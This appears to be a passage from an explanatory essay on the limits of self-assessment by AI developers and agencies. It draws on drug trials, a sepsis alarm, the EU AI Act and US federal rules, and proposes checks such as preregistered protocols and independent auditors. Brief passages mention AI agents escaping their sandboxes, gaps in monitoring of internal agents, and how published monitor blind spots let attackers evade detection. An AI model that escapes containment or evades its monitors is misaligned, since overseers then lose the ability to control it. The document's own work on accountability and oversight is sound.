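| Unclear files, 120 a day | 1,500 | 150 | 30 | 54 |
| Unclear files, 40 a day | 1,500 | 150 | 90 | 27 |

One team analyses only the weeks with 120 files a day, because caseworkers have had that load for most of the past year. It leaves out the unclear files, because the assessors disagreed about some of them and the team wants a reliable ground truth. The remaining 4,500 claims had 85 errors with caseworkers and 45 without. The team reports that removing caseworkers almost halves errors.

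A second team analyses the weeks with 40 files a day, because the agency's staffing rules set that limit. It keeps the unclear files and lets a majority of three assessors settle the disputed ones. On these 6,000 claims there were 136 errors with caseworkers and 195 without, so the team reports that removing caseworkers increases errors by 43%.

Neither team has written anything false, and an experienced evaluator could defend each choice. A reader who saw only one report could not know that the other was possible. Running the assessment with every combination of the two choices shows more than either report alone.

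| Effect of removal on errors | Clear files | Unclear files | All files |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 files a day | 40 fewer | 24 fewer | 64 fewer |
| 40 files a day | 4 fewer | 63 more | 59 more |
| All weeks | 44 fewer | 39 more | 5 fewer |

Six of the nine results favour removal, but a simple count is misleading because the grid shows that the result depends mostly on workload. Caseworkers with 120 files a day do harm, while those with 40 help a lot on unclear files and hardly at all on clear ones. The agency has therefore learned that its staffing affects whether human oversight helps, which neither team reported.

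Neither team considered having caseworkers read only the 3,000 unclear files. Caseworkers would then have a quarter as much to read and could probably work at the slower pace. At the rates in the table, the agency would then make 264 errors, compared with 395 under its present arrangement and 390 with no caseworkers.

### Choices that leave no trace

A careful reader might at least notice that the first team used only 4,500 of the 12,000 claims. Other choices are harder to spot.

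An agency may count only the harms that its database already records. Caseworkers may also help claimants by telling them which document is missing before they lose a month's money. An assessment that counts only wrong decisions leaves out this help.

A developer may also count savings as a safety benefit. For example, it might report that removing human oversight saves €500,000 a year in salaries, and that this money could pay for faster appeals. This is a safety benefit only if the agency commits the money to appeals. Even then, the developer should report the effect of removing oversight both with and without the extra spending, since the agency might later cut the appeals budget.

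Stopping an evaluation early is a subtler problem. Suppose removing human oversight makes no difference, and evaluators test for a difference at the usual 5% level once all the data are in. They have a 2.5% chance of wrongly finding that removal helps. If they run the test after each fifth of the data and stop as soon as removal looks significantly better, the chance rises to about 7%. Drug trials use stricter thresholds for these early tests, and AI evaluators could do the same.

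Withholding results has a larger effect. An agency might remove human oversight in ten offices, again with no real effect, while chance alone moves the number of errors in each office up or down by about 20 (one standard deviation). If the agency published only the three best offices as case studies, they would show an average of about 21 fewer errors per office. Each case study would be accurate, but the apparent benefit would come entirely from leaving out the other seven offices.

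### A sepsis alarm and the drug trials

Medicine has the longest record of comparing developers' results with other people's. Epic, an American company that supplies hospital records software, built a model to warn staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 in its internal documents. The AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient who does not, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

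Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. At the alarm threshold they used, the model missed 67% of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, although it raised an alarm for 18% of all patients. Of the patients with sepsis, it identified 183 (7%) whom clinicians had not treated with antibiotics in time. This 7% comes closest to measuring what the model could add to the clinicians' work.

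Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model as a hospital should before using it. The objection has some merit, and the study covered only one hospital system. But in 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model, changed its definition of when sepsis begins, and advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients' data before using it.

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024), a later study from Michigan, shows how much the result can depend on which predictions are counted. The AUC was 0.87 when every prediction the model made during a patient's stay was included, 0.62 when only predictions from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis were included, and 0.53 when only those from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture were included. Doctors had often begun to suspect sepsis by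 the time of the later predictions, and the model could use the tests and drugs they ordered as evidence of that suspicion.

A model whose predictions partly reflect clinicians' suspicions will look accurate as long as clinicians are there to form them. If a hospital used the model instead of clinicians to decide whom to examine, the model would lose some of the information it depends on.

Drug trials suggest that studies funded by a product's manufacturer generally favour the product. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017), a review for Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical research, combined 75 papers comparing manufacturer-sponsored studies with studies that had other funding. It found that sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. The sponsored studies did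 no worse on standard measures of quality, such as random assignment, and did better on blinding.

So the bias, if it is one, must come largely from choices that a quality checklist does not cover. For example, a company might compare its drug with too low a dose of a rival's. Heres and colleagues (2006) found that in company-sponsored trials comparing new antipsychotic drugs, the sponsor's drug came out ahead nine times out of ten, so the trials ranked the same drugs in contradictory ways. Non-inferiority tests do not protect against this. Flacco and colleagues (2015) found that 55 of 57 industry-funded non-inferiority and equivalence trials produced the result the sponsor wanted.

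Some of this has an innocent explanation, since companies have good reason to pay for trials of drugs they already expect to succeed. Similarly, an AI developer may propose removing human overseers only where its system is very good. Such selection could explain a run of favourable results, but not why two companies' drugs each beat the other in different trials.

### What AI developers report

AI developers can also report results selectively. Chatbot Arena is a website where people vote on answers from two unnamed chatbots, and developers advertise their places in its ranking. Singh and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that a few companies could test many versions in private and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released its Llama 4 models. If 27 versions are equally good, the best score among them will on average be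 about two standard errors too high. The site's operators disputed parts of the analysis, and several of the researchers worked for Cohere, a competitor of Meta's, so they may have had an interest in the findings.

Developers of AI agents often publish no safety test results. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer et al., 2026) covers 30 prominent agents. For 25 of them, the developers had disclosed no results from internal safety tests, and for 23 there was no information about third-party testing. This shows that evidence is missing, not that it is biased, but a buyer cannot tell whether a developer that disclosed nothing ran no tests or withheld unfavorable results.

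Developers also report on some harms less thoroughly than others. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel et al., 2025) examined 186 reports that developers issued with new models and 183 later evaluations. The developers' reporting on social harms was sparse and often superficial, and their reporting on bias and environmental effects had declined over time. Outside evaluators covered bias and harmful content more thoroughly.

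Companies' risk scores for their own AI systems may be less reliable than they appear. Murphy and Matthews (2026), in *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective*, point out that teams score likelihood and impact largely by subjective judgment. Teams often have strong reasons to call a risk manageable, because a higher score may delay the launch or require expensive controls. The researchers propose replacing these judgments with 64 verifiable factors, such as whether the team has tested for bias and how often security incidents occur.

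Checkable facts are an improvement because an outsider can dispute them. But the method cannot show whether an overseer helps. One factor is the system's level of autonomy, which Murphy and Matthews treat as increasing the damage when an unsupervised system fails. A company that removed its overseers would therefore get a worse score even if they had spoiled more decisions than they corrected. The bias now favours keeping overseers, but the scoring again assumes part of the answer.

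### Article 6(3): classifying a system out of the rules

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider's self-assessment can also decide whether the strictest rules apply at all. Annex III lists the sensitive uses, including public benefits, recruitment and asylum, that normally make a system high-risk. Article 6(3) exempts a system in one of these areas if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing decisions. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) quotes the four conditions, any one of which is enough:

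- the system performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of something a person has already done;
- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review;
- it performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk, so a provider could hardly use the exemption for software that evaluates a claimant's finances. The exemption more plausibly applies to software that sorts documents or checks whether a form is complete.

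FRA warns that providers could use this filter to avoid necessary safeguards. In its interviews, people who worked on the same system sometimes disagreed about whether it was high-risk. As an example of a dangerous "preparatory" task, FRA describes using software to analyse an asylum seeker's speech to help determine their country of origin. If the software is wrong and nobody corrects it, that person may be wrongly denied asylum. FRA wants a narrow reading of the filter, and wants the Commission to delete any condition that providers interpret too broadly.

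According to the law firm Freshfields, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, make clear that a system can still be high-risk when a person is involved. But the nature and degree of that involvement may support an argument that the system only does preparatory work for a decision, so human oversight can be part of the reason that the rules on oversight do not apply to a system.

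Suppose a company sells software that checks whether applications for income support are complete. A woman attaches a letter from her sister explaining a loan, but the software misses it and marks the application as incomplete. As long as a caseworker reads every file, the company has a reasonable case for the exemption, because the caseworker will probably find the letter. If the agency later drops the caseworker and automatically refuses incomplete applications, the same software determines who gets money. The exemption no longer applies, but the company that claimed it may never learn of the change. Under Article 25 of the Act, an agency that changes a system's intended purpose and so makes it high-risk takes on the provider's duties, but someone at the agency has to realise that it now has them.

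A public register is one way for outsiders to see which systems have been exempted. The Commission proposed abolishing the duty to register these systems as part of the 2026 amendments, but Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) reports that the attempt failed. The final law kept registration but reduced the information providers must enter. Its preamble, on the EU's law website EUR-Lex, calls registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability" but says the requirements should be more proportionate.

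The amendments deleted two items from the original list, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces. These were a short summary of the provider's grounds for considering the system not to be high-risk, and the member states where the system was available. The European Commission's *Annex VIII*, which shows the law as of 27 July 2026, still requires the provider's contact details; the system's name, intended purpose and status; and the condition or conditions on which the provider relies.

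A journalist or a claimants' group will therefore be able to find out that a company considers its software "preparatory", but not why. The provider must still document its assessment before it puts the system on the market, and national authorities can ask for it. The change shifts scrutiny from the public to officials, who first need a reason to ask. It also makes FRA's remedy harder to use, because the Commission can delete a condition only on "concrete and reliable evidence" that this is necessary, and the register was one obvious place to look for it. The public will see even less about systems used in law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control, because the Act limits the transparency of their register entries.

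Nobody can yet measure how often providers misuse the filter, because the classification rules for Annex III do not apply until December 2027. Bringing more systems under the high-risk rules would not end self-assessment, because for most uses listed in Annex III, the provider checks its own system against the requirements without an outside body.

### The April 2026 deadline in the United States

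American federal agencies assess their own use of AI, and their record is further along. Under M-25-21, they had until 3 April 2026 to apply the minimum practices to their high-impact AI or stop using it. The news site FedScoop asked 28 agencies how they had complied and reported the results in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

Some agencies changed the classification of systems from high-impact to not high-impact, so the requirements no longer applied to them. The Department of Energy reclassified both of the deployed systems it had listed as high-impact, which were Microsoft Copilot tools at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The Environmental Protection Agency reclassified an AI system for managing records. The agency's one remaining deployed high-impact system had not yet met all the requirements.

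These changes may well have been correct. An assistant that drafts emails probably does not determine anyone's rights, and the laboratory may have been too cautious the first time. But readers cannot tell from a new label whether the agency changed it because it had learned something about the system or because the deadline was near. A sentence explaining each change would help them judge.

Other agencies withdrew systems. The Department of Veterans Affairs retired four high-impact uses or moved them back to pre-deployment. It reported on its safeguards for the remaining 90, which include tools that help review colonoscopies and breast examinations. If the four systems had weak safeguards, this is how the rule should work.

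NASA told FedScoop that its only high-impact system had the proper guardrails, but it stated in its published inventory that it was still developing ways to monitor the system and had not completed an independent review. The State Department's two remaining high-impact systems had met some of the requirements, but its inventory contained no information about an appeal process for either. The Departments of Homeland Security, Justice, Transportation, Commerce, and Health and Human Services had published no update. Homeland Security's systems include Mobile Fortify, an app that agents use to photograph people and identify them by biometric matching.

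Hardly any agency used a waiver. When agencies published their plans in 2025, none stated that it had approved one, and only four confirmed that they had found no system that needed one, according to FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump* (2025). After the deadline, FedScoop described a single waiver. The Department of Energy had waived the independent review of a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, although it did not classify the tool as high-impact.

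The lack of waivers is poor evidence that agencies kept their human oversight, though some surely did. An agency needs a waiver only if it has itself classified a system as high-impact and fails to meet a requirement for that system. It can remove the need by reclassifying the system. Because M-25-21 asks for oversight that is suitable for the use, an agency could also stop approving individual decisions, keep an appeal process, and conclude that it still complies.

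The reporting forms would not reveal such a change. The Office of Management and Budget's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lists nine questions about risk management, which apply only to fully deployed systems that the reporting agency has determined are high-impact. Seven are multiple choice. The questions cover, for example, whether the system has an appropriate fail-safe and whether staff have had sufficient training. None covers whether a person approves decisions, how many files that person handles, or how often they change the result. An agency whose caseworkers sign 200 refusals an hour could therefore give the same answers as one whose caseworkers read every file.

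A year after the memorandum, FedScoop's survey had found no agency publicly arguing that human oversight made a system more dangerous. The missing waivers therefore leave others with no federal example of this argument to examine or copy.

### The case for letting developers assess themselves

The first argument for self-assessment is that developers have access that outsiders lack. Anthropic could plant dangerous commands in testers' sessions because it runs the product, while an outside researcher would have had to build an imitation of it. Reuel and colleagues criticize developers' reports but point out that only developers can disclose some facts, such as where their training data came from.

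Developers also understand their systems better than outside auditors do. An engineer who has spent a year on a model knows which inputs cause it to make errors, while an auditor with two weeks may test the wrong things. The sepsis researchers could not inspect how Epic had built its model, so they had to judge it by its scores.

Developers can also assess their systems faster than outside reviewers can. A company that updates its system every month can repeat an internal test each time, whereas an outside review of the April version may not appear until October. By then the system may no longer have human overseers, or the company may have fixed the fault that the reviewers found.

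Some secrecy is justified. If a company publishes exactly which actions its monitor overlooks, it tells attackers how to avoid detection. If it publishes its test questions, later models can learn the answers, and the test then measures very little. A benefits agency also cannot give claimants' bank records to everyone who wants to check its figures.

Finally, developers have a reason to disclose serious faults, because a company that hides one may face lawsuits and lose customers when people find out. Some companies do publish embarrassing results, as OpenAI did with its agents' escapes. The incentive is strongest for faults that people will eventually notice and trace to the company. It is weak when, for example, a system wrongly refuses a claim and the claimant believes the refusal was correct.

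These are good reasons for developers to run tests, but much weaker reasons for them to decide alone which tests count and which results others see. A company can use its own engineers and data to run a test that someone else designed, and a reviewer can read confidential results without publishing them.

### Five ways to check a self-assessment

The easiest remedy is to publish a protocol before seeing any results. In it, the organisation states which overseers and workload it will use as the baseline, which files it will include, which harms it will count, how it will weigh them, and when it will stop the test. It should also name the version of the AI or state how it will handle updates during the test. With such a protocol, the two teams in the invented example would have had to argue about workload before either knew which choice would help its side.

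Medical research suggests that requiring researchers to register their main outcome in advance can make a large difference to results. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Before 2000, 17 of 30 found a significant benefit. After 2000, when registration was required, 2 of 25 did. Registration may not explain the whole fall, because other things also changed, including the standard care that new treatments had to beat. Because these trials had public funding, the result also suggests that researchers can mislead themselves even without a commercial sponsor.

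A protocol works only if someone compares it with the final report. Goldacre and colleagues (2019) did this for 67 trials in five leading medical journals and found that the reports of 58 omitted planned outcomes or added new ones without disclosure. An organisation can still openly choose a weak baseline in its protocol, but critics then have time to object. This matters because, as Langer and colleagues point out, almost any form of oversight can be justified in hindsight as the best one possible.

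Internal reviewers can see nearly everything and can act before a launch, but they share an employer with the people they review. The EU's voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI tries to limit this problem by dividing responsibility for risk. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a developer must assign four responsibilities: owning a risk, supporting and monitoring its management, overseeing it, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. It must also give the people responsible enough staff, money and information.

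A benefits agency could apply the same idea. The manager whose budget gains from having fewer caseworkers would be responsible for the risk of removing them, and somebody who does not report to that manager would check the assessment. This check would probably catch careless mistakes and a badly chosen sample. It would help less if the head of the agency had already announced the savings.

Clients usually choose and pay their outside auditors. Duflo and colleagues (2013) tested how this arrangement affects pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired their own. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and had some of their measurements repeated. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories went on to pollute less.

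The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show which mattered most. Measuring smoke is also simpler than judging a caseworker's decisions. Still, the experiment is unusually direct evidence that auditors report more honestly when the client no longer controls their contract. A government could adopt the design for AI by choosing the auditors itself and collecting a fee from every organisation that wants to remove overseers from high-risk decisions.

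Unlike auditors, regulators can demand documents and forbid a change. They can also hold missing information against a company, as EASA did when aircraft manufacturers gave no details of their replacement for a second pilot. Most AI regulators have far less experience than EASA, and a regulator may also want a technology to succeed.

Outside researchers with deep access come closest to combining a developer's knowledge with freedom to criticise. In October 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a review that found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents. But such reviews depend on the developer's invitation, and the developer can decline to invite the same people again. There are also too few qualified researchers to examine every benefits office.

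An organisation should choose the checks on its own assessment according to the harm the system could cause. For a system that issues small refunds, a published protocol and an internal reviewer are probably enough. Before an agency stops having staff read a system's refusals of income support, it should also have an auditor it did not choose, who can select files at random from its records. For systems that could cause a catastrophe, reviewers need access to the developer's staff and internal tools, and a regulator should be able to act on what they find.

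### Is the reviewer independent?

The word "independent" on a report's cover guarantees very little, but a reader can test it with a few questions.

- Who chose the reviewer, and who could drop them next time? A reviewer who earns a large share of their income from one client has a reason to please that client, even if the fee for this review is fixed.
- Who chose the cases? A reviewer who received 200 files from the agency has checked 200 files that the agency was willing to show. One who drew them at random from the full list has checked the system.
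- Could the reviewer see the original outputs, the overseers' changes and any abandoned tests? Without the abandoned tests, a reviewer can confirm each published figure and miss the selection.
- Who controls publication? The developer may reasonably remove passwords or personal data. If it can delay the report indefinitely or delete a finding, readers should treat the report as the developer's own.
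- Could the reviewer question the baseline? Some contracts cover only whether the calculations are right. Under such a contract, a reviewer would have to approve both of the opposite verdicts on the invented data set.
- What happened after earlier criticism? If the developer changed its plans, or at least published a reply, the review had some force.

A reviewer's past decisions also help show whether their approval is reliable. If one system in five deserves a serious objection, a competent reviewer would approve 20 in a row only about 1% of the time. A longer run of approvals suggests that the reviewer sees only unusually good systems, misses faults, or doesn't report them. An agency can distinguish these explanations by secretly adding known errors to a sample of files before the review starts and counting how many appear in the report.
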